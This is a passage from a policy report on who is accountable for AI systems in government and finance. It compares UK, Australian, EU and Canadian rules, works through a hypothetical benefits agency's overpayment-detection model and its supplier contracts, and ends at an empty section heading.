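None of the senior management functions is specifically for AI, and both regulators have told Parliament they don't need one. In early 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expected attention to fall on the head of operations and technology, with the chief risk officer responsible for risk controls. But it thought a manager who runs, say, insurance claims would be unlikely to escape responsibility for an AI tool in that area by pointing to either of them. An earlier industry forum's report, *BoE and FCA AI Forum*, similarly suggested that one or more senior managers could hold overall responsibility for AI, with business areas accountable beneath them.

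Establishing what counts as reasonable is harder. Addleshaw Goddard drew on past cases about computer systems and concluded that managers must consider carefully what a tool is for, what it depends on, how their firm tests and approves it, and how well it performs in use. It then described a hypothetical case in which these steps might not be enough. A manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after advice that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm.

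Addleshaw Goddard saw strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but called the point arguable under the current rules. Much would depend on what the manager did next, which the example leaves out. The duty covers continuing breaches as well as new ones, so a manager who approved the tool sensibly could still be at fault for leaving it on for three months after complaints began. The benefits agency also tolerates a 5% error rate. Its owner would be in a better position than this manager if the agency had recorded who accepted that rate, why, and how caseworkers would catch the errors.

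People also disagree about how well managers must understand the AI they answer for. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry think it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect that understanding. The House of Commons Treasury Committee heard evidence that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. A supplier may also refuse to reveal enough for a proper examination. The FCA has the better argument where managers can choose whether to use a tool, because they can decline it if they cannot find out how it fails. However, Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that uncertainty under the regime had led some firms to hold back AI tools. Some of those tools might have served customers better than the existing process did.

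Firms have mostly asked for clearer guidance within the regime and have not asked to be released from it. *FS2/23* (2023), the Bank of England's summary of responses to a consultation on AI, reports that respondents considered the existing rules sufficient to deal with the risks.

### The 2026 reforms

The government and the regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. The first changes, which took effect on 24 April 2026, were small. The FCA (2026) doubled the validity of criminal records checks to six months and gave firms 12 weeks to submit an application for a new senior manager under the rule on temporary cover.

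Larger changes need an act of Parliament. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes that for some senior roles a firm could assess a candidate itself and notify the regulator, instead of waiting for approval. Under this "dual-track system", as Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) called it, notified managers would have all the same duties as approved ones. The Treasury also plans to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from statute and let the regulators write their own.

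Most of the 58 responses to the Treasury's consultation supported the direction of the reforms. A minority worried that without an outside check, firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a group's headquarters. Some also warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave gaps in accountability or put too much responsibility on the remaining managers.

Respondents complained about having to update statements for temporary delegation, interim cover and changed reporting lines. The paperwork may well be excessive, but staff are most likely to be wrong about who owns a system during these changes. Some respondents suggested that firms could record smaller changes internally. That should be enough for an AI system, provided the record shows who had the power to stop it on any given day.

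### When AI acts with less supervision

The duty of responsibility is easiest to apply when people make the decisions. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, drew on 140 written submissions and described five roles that a person can have in relation to an AI system:

1. An operator uses AI as a tool.
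2. A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
3. A person using AI as a consultant gets recommendations from it and decides.
4. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
5. An observer monitors the results while the AI acts within agreed limits.

No firm argued that the accountability model for senior managers should change, and Mills did not recommend a new senior function for AI. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review considered the regime effective for the first three roles and saw strain in the last two. If a model is opaque and its behaviour changes over time, it is harder to tell which manager was responsible in practice, and harder for that manager to show that they took reasonable steps. Mills suggested clearer guidance on those steps and better tools for testing systems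 before and during use.

Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes the review's position that firms and individuals "remain accountable for outcomes", even where they do not directly control parts of a model's behaviour. This position is defensible as long as the manager could have stopped using the model.

The benefits agency already uses two of these modes. When the model flags a claim and a caseworker decides whether there is a debt, the model is a consultant. When software drafts the letter and a caseworker signs it off, the caseworker is an approver. If the agency sent letters about small debts automatically, its staff would become observers, and the owner could no longer point to a caseworker's judgement in each case. The owner would instead have to justify the limits by showing who decided what counts as a small debt, how the agency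 tested that limit, and what staff did when errors appeared.

Kirk and colleagues advised firms that merely saying a person remains "in the loop" is unlikely to satisfy the regime. They recommended writing down what the person should do, when they can intervene, and how they escalate a problem. They also recommended updating senior managers' statements of responsibilities as systems become more autonomous.

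In January, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas covered by the examples: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and resilience when systems fail. It advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) highlights the regulator's concern about firms that depend too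 much on their suppliers.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the examples help. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. If he is right, managers still cannot be sure how the FCA would treat Addleshaw Goddard's 5% case. They may find out through enforcement, as Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expected the regulator to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 firms.

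In November the FCA addressed AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. So a British manager cannot hand accountability to an agent, though the regulators have yet to settle what a reasonable manager does to supervise one.

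### Australia's two kinds of accountable person

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires Australian federal agencies to name people at two levels. An "accountable official" answers for how the agency carries out the government's AI policy as a whole. They tell the Digital Transformation Agency about new high-risk uses, respond to its requests for information and take part in government-wide discussions. The official can be an individual or the chair of a body, and an agency can divide the role among several officials. They should have enough authority and influence to get the policy carried out across the agency.

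An "accountable use case owner" answers for a particular use of AI. The owner registers it with the accountable official, conducts an impact assessment, monitors the use regularly and repeats the assessment when necessary. The owner has further duties for high-risk uses. The owner must know the policy and Australia's AI ethics principles, and should be able to spot emerging risks or get help from someone who can.

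The agency records each use in the register that it shares with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The required fields cover:

- the name, reference number and description of the use;
- the type of AI, the area of government work and the way the agency uses it;
- whether the use is at the discovery, operating or retirement stage;
- how far the agency has applied the government's technical standard for AI;
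- the owner's name and email address;
- why the use falls under the policy;
- the risk ratings before and after safeguards, and the date of the latest impact assessment;
- for high-risk uses, the dates of the last and next reviews.

With this register, an auditor can find out in minutes whom to ask about a system, which was not always possible at the tax office. But the standard includes authority and influence only in its description of the accountable official. A use case owner could meet every requirement in it without being able to stop the system, and the required fields don't show whether they can. The fields also omit the owner's deputy and the body the owner reports to. By contrast, a regulator can question British senior managers and act against them. The Australian approach is much cheaper, which matters for an agency with dozens of low-risk tools, and agencies can add fields for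 systems that could do serious harm.

### One owner or several

The Australian standard lets an agency split ownership of an AI use, for example between its business and technology areas, and recommends that agencies consider sharing accountability with their technology staff. A good argument for sharing is that the head of debt recovery knows what a wrong debt letter does to a claimant but may not understand why the model produced it, and the head of data may have the opposite problem. Making one of them answer for everything can seem unfair, and that person may miss problems that the other would have caught.

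The case for a single owner is that people neglect shared duties, because each can reasonably assume that someone else is handling them. The tax office's ethics panel, which nobody convened for more than two years, may be an example, though one panel does not prove the general point. A single owner can be negligent too, but then it is at least clear who should have acted.

The PRA distinguishes between sharing a role and splitting it. When two people share a role, each is accountable for all of it. For example, two people of equal rank might jointly head a bank's wholesale division, one focusing on equities and the other on bonds and currencies. If something goes wrong in equities, the PRA can ask both to show that they took reasonable steps, though it may consider how they divided the work in practice. When people split a role, each is accountable for only part of it, which the PRA normally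 does not allow. The exception is the head of operations and technology role, which a bank can split if the people are equally senior, their statements of responsibilities are unambiguous and no part of the job is missing. The PRA does not expect more than three people to split it.

The PRA's caution about splitting responsibility seems right for AI, because many failures result from a mismatch between a model and the work it supports. Suppose the benefits agency makes the head of debt recovery the business owner and the head of data the technical owner. Parliament changes the benefit rules, and wrong flags rise from 12 a week to 24. The head of debt recovery asks the head of data to fix the model. The head of data finds that the software works as designed and the input data are intact, and concludes that the cause must be the new rules, which are a business matter. Retraining the model will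 take six weeks, so the head of data suggests raising the score that triggers a flag in the meantime. The head of debt recovery refuses because the agency would recover less money.

Both have done their own part of the job. But if the argument lasts until the retraining is finished, the model will wrongly flag 144 people, 72 more than the agency tolerates. The extra flags add up to $108,000 in alleged debts that people do not owe.

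The agency can keep both experts and close this gap by saying in advance who decides when they disagree. If that is the head of debt recovery, they are the accountable owner and the head of data is an adviser with duties of their own. If only the chief executive can settle a disagreement, the chief executive is the real owner, even if the register lists someone else, and needs to see the weekly figures. The two experts can also share ownership fully, as in the PRA's example, if each can stop the system without the other's consent. This fails if both must agree to stop it, because either can then keep a faulty system running by doing nothing.

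### Responsibility charts

Many organisations record who does what in a RACI chart, which lists tasks in rows and people in columns. Its four letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible person does the task, and the accountable person answers for the result and has the final decision. People marked "consulted" give their views beforehand, while those marked "informed" hear about it. Each task should have exactly one accountable person. The benefits agency's chart might look like this:

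| Task | Head of debt recovery | Head of data | Caseworkers | Agency lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the score that triggers a flag | A | R | C | C |
| Examine a flagged claim | A | I | R | C |
| Retrain the model | A | R | C | I |
| Suspend the model | A | R | I | I |

A chart like this is quick to make and shows which tasks have nobody to do them. But it can name one accountable person for each task and still leave the agency with nobody accountable for the result. If the head of data were accountable for retraining and the head of debt recovery for the score, every row would have a single A, but neither person would answer for the wrong-flag rate, which depends on both tasks. The remedy is to add a row for the result, such as "Keep wrong flags at or below 5%", and give its A to someone who can change everything that affects it.

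Charts also fail when they list only routine work. Staff may divide up the monthly report but forget to include suspending the model, because nobody has done it yet. Other charts put an A next to a committee, which is hard to reach urgently outside working hours, or next to a junior project manager who would need permission for anything important. If too many people have a C, the owner may wait for everyone's views, and a right to be consulted can gradually become a veto.

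Even a well-made chart leaves out much of what makes someone accountable, such as how quickly they must act, what information they receive and which board or regulator can question them. It also goes out of date whenever someone changes jobs. It works best as a supplement to the owner's entry in the register.

### The benefits agency's owner entry

The agency can start with the Australian fields and add those that would let an outsider check the owner's power. This is a shortened version of its entry:

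| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Overpayment detection: a machine learning model screens 400,000 claims a year and flags 12,000 for caseworkers to examine |
| Stage and risk | Operating; high risk before safeguards |
| Accountable owner | The head of debt recovery, with name, email address and the date they took over |
| Powers | Can change the score, suspend the model and pay for manual selection of claims without anyone's permission |
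| Answers to | The agency's board |
| Information | The number of wrong flags, every Monday; any planned change to the model, before it happens |
| Time | Half a day a week, which the owner's manager has agreed to |
| Deputy | A named senior manager in debt recovery, with the same powers whenever the owner is away |
| Technical lead | The head of data, who reports faults to the owner and carries out an order to suspend the model the same day |
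| Disagreements | The owner decides. The head of data can appeal to the chief executive, but a suspended model stays off in the meantime |
| Handover | Known faults, unresolved warnings and pending changes, with the signatures of the outgoing and incoming owners |

The head of appeals remains responsible for reviewing disputed debts, and the owner cannot overrule those reviews. The model still has one owner, because the head of appeals decides whether a particular claimant owes money, while the owner decides whether the agency keeps using the model. The owner still has to see the results of appeals. If claimants keep winning for the same reason, the owner has to explain to the board why the agency is still using the model.

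The agency should keep old entries when it appoints a new owner. A claimant may dispute a debt two years after the letter arrived, and the board will then need to know who could have stopped the model on the day it flagged the claim.

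## Dividing duties between suppliers and users of an AI system

According to the owner's entry in the register, the head of debt recovery will be told about any planned change to the model before it happens. If the agency built the model, the head of data can ensure this. If the agency bought it, the supplier decides what changes and when, and may not have to tell the agency unless a law or contract requires it.

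The agency still has to justify its decisions to claimants and courts. The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, because that evidence is split among several companies (Jankov and Piernot, 2026, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*).

### One flag and four parties

Suppose the agency buys its overpayment software from a supplier, which built it on a language model from a large AI developer. A claimant truthfully reports earning $1,000 a fortnight. The employer's pay record shows $2,000 for four weeks, but the language model reads this as $2,000 for two weeks. The claimant now seems to have hidden half their income, so the software flags the claim.

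| Party | Part in the decision | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model that reads the pay record | Test results, the date of each new version, its own server logs |
| Integrator (the agency's supplier) | Writes the instructions for the language model and the program that scores the claim | The instructions, the scoring code, perhaps the language model's reading of the record |
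| Deployer (the agency) | Chooses the software and sets the score that triggers a flag | The claim, the flag and the score |
| Front-line user (a caseworker) | Decides whether the claimant owes money | The original pay record and the reasons for the decision |

A careful caseworker would check the pay record and close the file. But the agency also needs to know how many other people the software has misread and when the misreadings began, which it cannot work out from the flag alone. The integrator could find the misreadings if it kept the language model's output, and the developer may be the only party that knows what changed in a new version.

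Jankov and Piernot write that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the instructions, the settings or any later processing. Without those records, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed result.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to pay for its AI system's mistakes even if it cannot explain them. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of booking the first. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline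 could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian body that decides small claims, held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told people. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

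Missing evidence also hurt the airline. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. When a party withholds relevant evidence "without sufficient explanation", an adjudicator may assume the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Air Canada could presumably have found its own fares. It is less clear whether a supplier's refusal to provide logs would count as a sufficient explanation.

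The Air Canada chatbot case was a small claim about a website, so it has limited weight as a precedent. The decision also doesn't mention a supplier. If another company built the chatbot, Air Canada's chance of recovering the money from that company would probably have depended on their contract.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties for high-risk systems to providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a party that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An agency that built its own model would be both a provider and a deployer.

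The benefits agency's software would be high-risk if the agency were in the EU. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a tool that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate. The Commission reasons that the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or a possible refusal. That reasoning makes it hard to argue, as American officials did about hiring tools, that a human's independent review takes a tool out of the high-risk category. The Commission exempts some narrower tools, such as one that only summarises medical reports for a case handler who must read the relevant information anyway.

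The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment against the EU AI Act's requirements, then register it and correct faults, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The deployer's duties, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it and telling the provider about risks. A public authority must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers can overlook these duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, lists "That is the vendor's job" as a misconception among deployers.

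Both parties must keep the system's automatic logs, but only those "under their control". *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a provider that uses someone else's model over the internet typically cannot see the logs kept at that end. In the benefits case, the agency and its supplier might both lack the record that shows when the misreading began.

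The Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider and its own suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The deployer is not a party to that agreement. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, since a provider cannot sign an agreement with a company it has never dealt with. He would also limit the legal duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider for the high-risk system. Large suppliers would benefit from that limit, and Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Still, using existing contracts seems more workable than signing dozens of separate agreements, provided every contract in the chain contains matching terms.

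### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways this can happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
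- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The benefits agency would meet the last condition if it licensed a general-purpose chatbot and instructed it to pick out suspicious claims. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the agency would have a provider's duties but no right under this article to the information it needs to meet them, so it should read the chatbot's terms of use before it builds anything.

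It is sometimes unclear whether a change to an AI system is a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a retailer that uses a vendor's own settings page to adjust how a hiring system scores candidates and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change. The agency's manager makes a very similar change when they lower the score that triggers a flag. CERRE also considers a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the original assessment anticipated. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases in June 2026. Until they settle the question, an agency can reduce its risk by asking the supplier to state in writing which settings the agency may change, and within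 what range.

### The timetable

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in benefits or hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

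Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, *Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An EU benefits agency that starts using its software in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before the Act's high-risk duties apply. Other laws, such as those on data protection, would still apply, but the agency's power over its supplier would come mostly from their contract.

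### Contract terms that let an owner act

Public buyers can base that contract on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), though the Commission calls it a working document and not its official position. A lighter version for AI that isn't high-risk covers matters such as documentation, logging and monitoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticised an earlier draft because buyers might opportunistically choose the lighter version. The benefits agency should start from the stricter one.

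Six terms matter most to an accountable owner. The periods below are illustrative.

| Term | What the agency's contract could require |
|---|---|
| Access to logs | For each flag, the model version, the instructions, the language model's reading of the pay record, and the score, within one working day of a request |
| Notice before changes | Ten working days' notice of any change that could alter which claims the software flags, with access to the new version for testing |
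| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of the supplier learning about a fault that could cause wrong flags, including a fault that another customer found |
| Audit | Access for the agency or an independent auditor to test results and change records, once a year and after any serious fault |
| Earlier version | The previous version stays available for 90 days after a change, and the supplier restores it within four hours of a request |
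| Exit | The agency can leave without penalty if the supplier breaks these terms, takes its data and logs with it, and keeps the service for six months while it finds a replacement |

The contract should also specify how long the supplier keeps the logs. The AI Act's minimum for deployers is six months, which is too short if a claimant can dispute a debt two years later.

Suppliers often prefer to give notice only of "material" changes, but then the supplier decides what is material. In a hypothetical hospital described by CERRE, one vendor recalibrates a system that rates patients' risk before surgery, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Another vendor's system uses those ratings to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery, and it may now perform worse even though it hasn't been changed. The first vendor could honestly consider its update a routine improvement and might not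 report it. The customer is better placed to judge the effect on its own work, so it needs to hear about the change.

The hardest term to get is continued access to an earlier version. Old versions cost money to run and may have security flaws, so a supplier can reasonably ask for a time limit and for permission to install urgent security fixes with same-day notice. The integrator also cannot restore a language model that the model's developer has withdrawn, so it needs a commitment of at least 90 days' access from the developer before it promises 90 days to the agency.

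### When the supplier refuses

A small agency has little influence over a global AI company and may have to choose between the standard terms and no product. It should use what bargaining power it has to secure notice of changes and access to the earlier version, because it can partly replace the other terms with its own work. It can save every input and output with the date and, where the supplier reveals it, the version number. It can also keep a few hundred old claims whose correct results it knows, and run them through the software each morning before any new flags reach caseworkers. If the results shift overnight, something has changed, even if the supplier did not announce it. This test catches only faults that affect the kinds of claims in the sample.

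A supplier that refuses to show its records to customers may agree to show them to a trusted third party. Schnurr suggests using one to check sensitive information and keep it confidential. The agency would get the third party's conclusion without seeing the records, which is weaker than an audit of its own but better than the supplier's word. The supplier is also less likely to refuse a narrow request, such as "Send us the error rate for people paid every four weeks, which we need for our monitoring duty", than a broad one, such as "Send us your test results".

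Agencies that buy the same product can negotiate together or favour an integrator that already has good terms with the product's developer. If an agency still cannot get notice of changes or a way to reverse them, it should probably not let the software choose whom to investigate. If it goes ahead anyway, the owner should record which terms are missing, what the agency does instead and who accepted the risk.

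### A Friday update

Suppose the agency has all six terms. The supplier gives ten working days' notice of a new version, and the head of data tests it on 300 old claims. It passes, but only two of the 300 claimants were paid every four weeks. The supplier installs the update on Friday evening, and it starts reading four-week pay records as fortnightly ones. On Monday, caseworkers find 12 wrong flags among the day's 48, up from the usual two or three.

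| When | Who does what | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | The caseworkers' team leader, who knows about the update, warns the owner and the head of data | Notice before changes |
| Tuesday afternoon | The count reaches 24, the agency's trigger. The owner suspends the model, and the head of data switches it off | The owner's powers in the register |
| Tuesday afternoon | The head of data reports the fault to the supplier and asks for the logs of all 96 flags since the update | Access to logs |
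| Wednesday morning | The supplier reports that another customer found the same fault on Tuesday | Incident notice |
| Wednesday | The logs show that the misreadings began with the new version. The supplier restores the old one, the head of data tests it, and the owner allows staff to use it again | Earlier version |
| Wednesday to Friday | Caseworkers re-examine debts they confirmed since the update, and the head of appeals pauses recovery of the doubtful ones | Access to logs, and the agency's own duties |
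| The next month | An independent auditor examines why the supplier's tests missed the fault | Audit |
| If the supplier withdraws the old version before it repairs the new one | The owner ends the contract and moves to another product | Exit |

The owner suspends the model without waiting for the supplier to find the cause. By Tuesday evening, the 24 wrong flags represent $36,000 in alleged debts. If the owner had learned of the problem only from the following Monday's report, there would have been 60 wrong flags, representing $90,000. If the repair took six weeks and the agency had no right to the earlier version, the owner would have to choose between selecting claims by hand and accepting about 360 wrong flags, five times the tolerated number.

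The count of 24 includes only the flags that caseworkers rejected. Some of the other 72 may also be wrong, because a hurried caseworker could have accepted the software's figure without opening the pay record. Staff can use the logs to pick out the people paid every four weeks and check them first, instead of having to reopen all 72 files.

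## Deciding where a person must approve or review

The agency caught the fault in the Friday update because its caseworkers were rejecting wrong flags. How far an agency can trust human review depends on which cases reviewers see, whether they see them before the decision takes effect, and how long they have for each one.

### Four kinds of human review

| Kind of review | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
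|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each decision | Nothing takes effect until a person agrees | It can protect every individual before any harm occurs | It is expensive, and people stop looking closely when nearly every case is fine |
| Review of a sample | Staff re-examine a random selection of cases | It measures the error rate cheaply, including errors that nobody has complained about | Errors outside the sample stay uncorrected |
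| Review on request | A person re-examines a case when someone objects | Staff spend their time on cases that somebody thinks are wrong | Many people don't notice an error or don't know how to object |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | A person watches the overall results and can change or stop the system | It works when decisions are too fast or too numerous to read | Individual errors pass unnoticed |

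Having a person approve each decision beforehand makes most sense when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and when that person has information the system lacks. The same reasoning supports having a person approve an AI agent's more drastic actions, such as deleting records. The benefits agency's caseworkers can open the original pay record, which the model may have misread. If they saw only the model's score, they would have no grounds to disagree with it.

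Sampling would be a poor replacement for reviewing every flag. Suppose the agency read only 24 of its 240 weekly flags. At the tolerated error rate, it would find about one wrong flag a week, and the other 11 people wrongly flagged would get debt letters. If the error rate doubled, it would find two or three a week instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. But sampling is a good way to check the caseworkers, by having a second person re-examine some of the debts they confirmed. A small sample of the 388,000 claims the model did not flag would also show what it misses.

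Review on request is common where the volume of decisions is very large. Online platforms in the EU can remove posts automatically, but qualified staff must be involved when a user complains. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, it is unclear whether such late review can correct the errors in automated removals or prevent the harm they cause. The delay is worse for a benefits claimant, whose rent may be due before anyone looks at the complaint.

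These kinds of review work better in combination. The agency can have a caseworker approve every debt, a second caseworker check a sample of the approved debts, and the owner watch the weekly count of wrong flags. Review on request then catches some of what the others miss.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government ties the amount of human review to the likely harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in effect since 2019 and applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered even if it only gives a score or a summary to an officer who makes the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the directive may also extend to AI agents that delegate or transact.

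Unlike M-25-21 in the United States, the directive also covers software that follows rules written by humans. The exceptions include systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from legislation. A Canadian system like Robodebt would probably be covered, because Robodebt averaged a person's income over the year instead of judging when they had earned it. A department might still argue that dividing annual income by 26 is only a calculation.

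The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that a department fills in before it builds a system. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department will reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its risk score. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, then determines the impact level.

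The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The last two columns of this table come from its draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government revised parts of the draft before adopting it, so departments should take the exact wording from the final text.

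| Level | Score | Likely effects | Human involvement | Who approves the system before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and easy to reverse | The system can decide alone. People check its quality and can override it | The assistant deputy minister who runs the programme |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | As at Level I | As at Level I |
| III | 51–75% | High and difficult to reverse | A person reviews the system's output for accuracy and makes the final decision | The deputy head, the department's top official |
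| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | As at Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The previous version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels, but no one had to approve the operation of a system at the two lower levels. The draft made a named senior official responsible for that approval. It also required departments to record every human override of the system and use those records to find problems.

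The step from Level II to Level III matters most, because a system at Level II or below can decide a case without a person looking at it. A department with some control over its answers can end up at Level II instead of Level III. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but the 15% deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. That may be reasonable if the safeguards are good, but consultations and audit trails do not replace a person reading the file. The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend, because a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. Ignorance about a risk can therefore lower the impact level.

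The benefits agency should treat its debts as Level III, whatever level the questionnaire produced. It can refund a wrongly deducted $1,500, but it may not be able to reverse an eviction that results from the deduction.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having a person take the last step.

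In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA had not refused the loan itself, so it was unclear whether Article 22 applied to it. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a company that didn't know how the score had been calculated.

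If the benefits agency were in the EU, it would have to ask how strongly its caseworkers draw on the model's flags. The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another, and it set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A high rate of agreement does not settle the question either, because diligent and careless caseworkers are hard to tell apart from the totals. If 95% of the flags are right, a diligent caseworker will confirm about 95% of them, and one who never opens a file will confirm 100%.

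Regulators look at what the reviewer can do and actually does. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the authority's final guidance requires manageable workloads and real authority to override. Most of the employers whose recruitment tools the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the ICO saw evidence that the employers were using them to make solely automated ones.

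The EU AI Act adds requirements for the design of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a system that people can effectively oversee while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
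- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can do great harm.

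An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has no such test for whether someone is sufficiently aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition, under which oversight is effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which an agency can measure.

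### Whether reviewers catch errors

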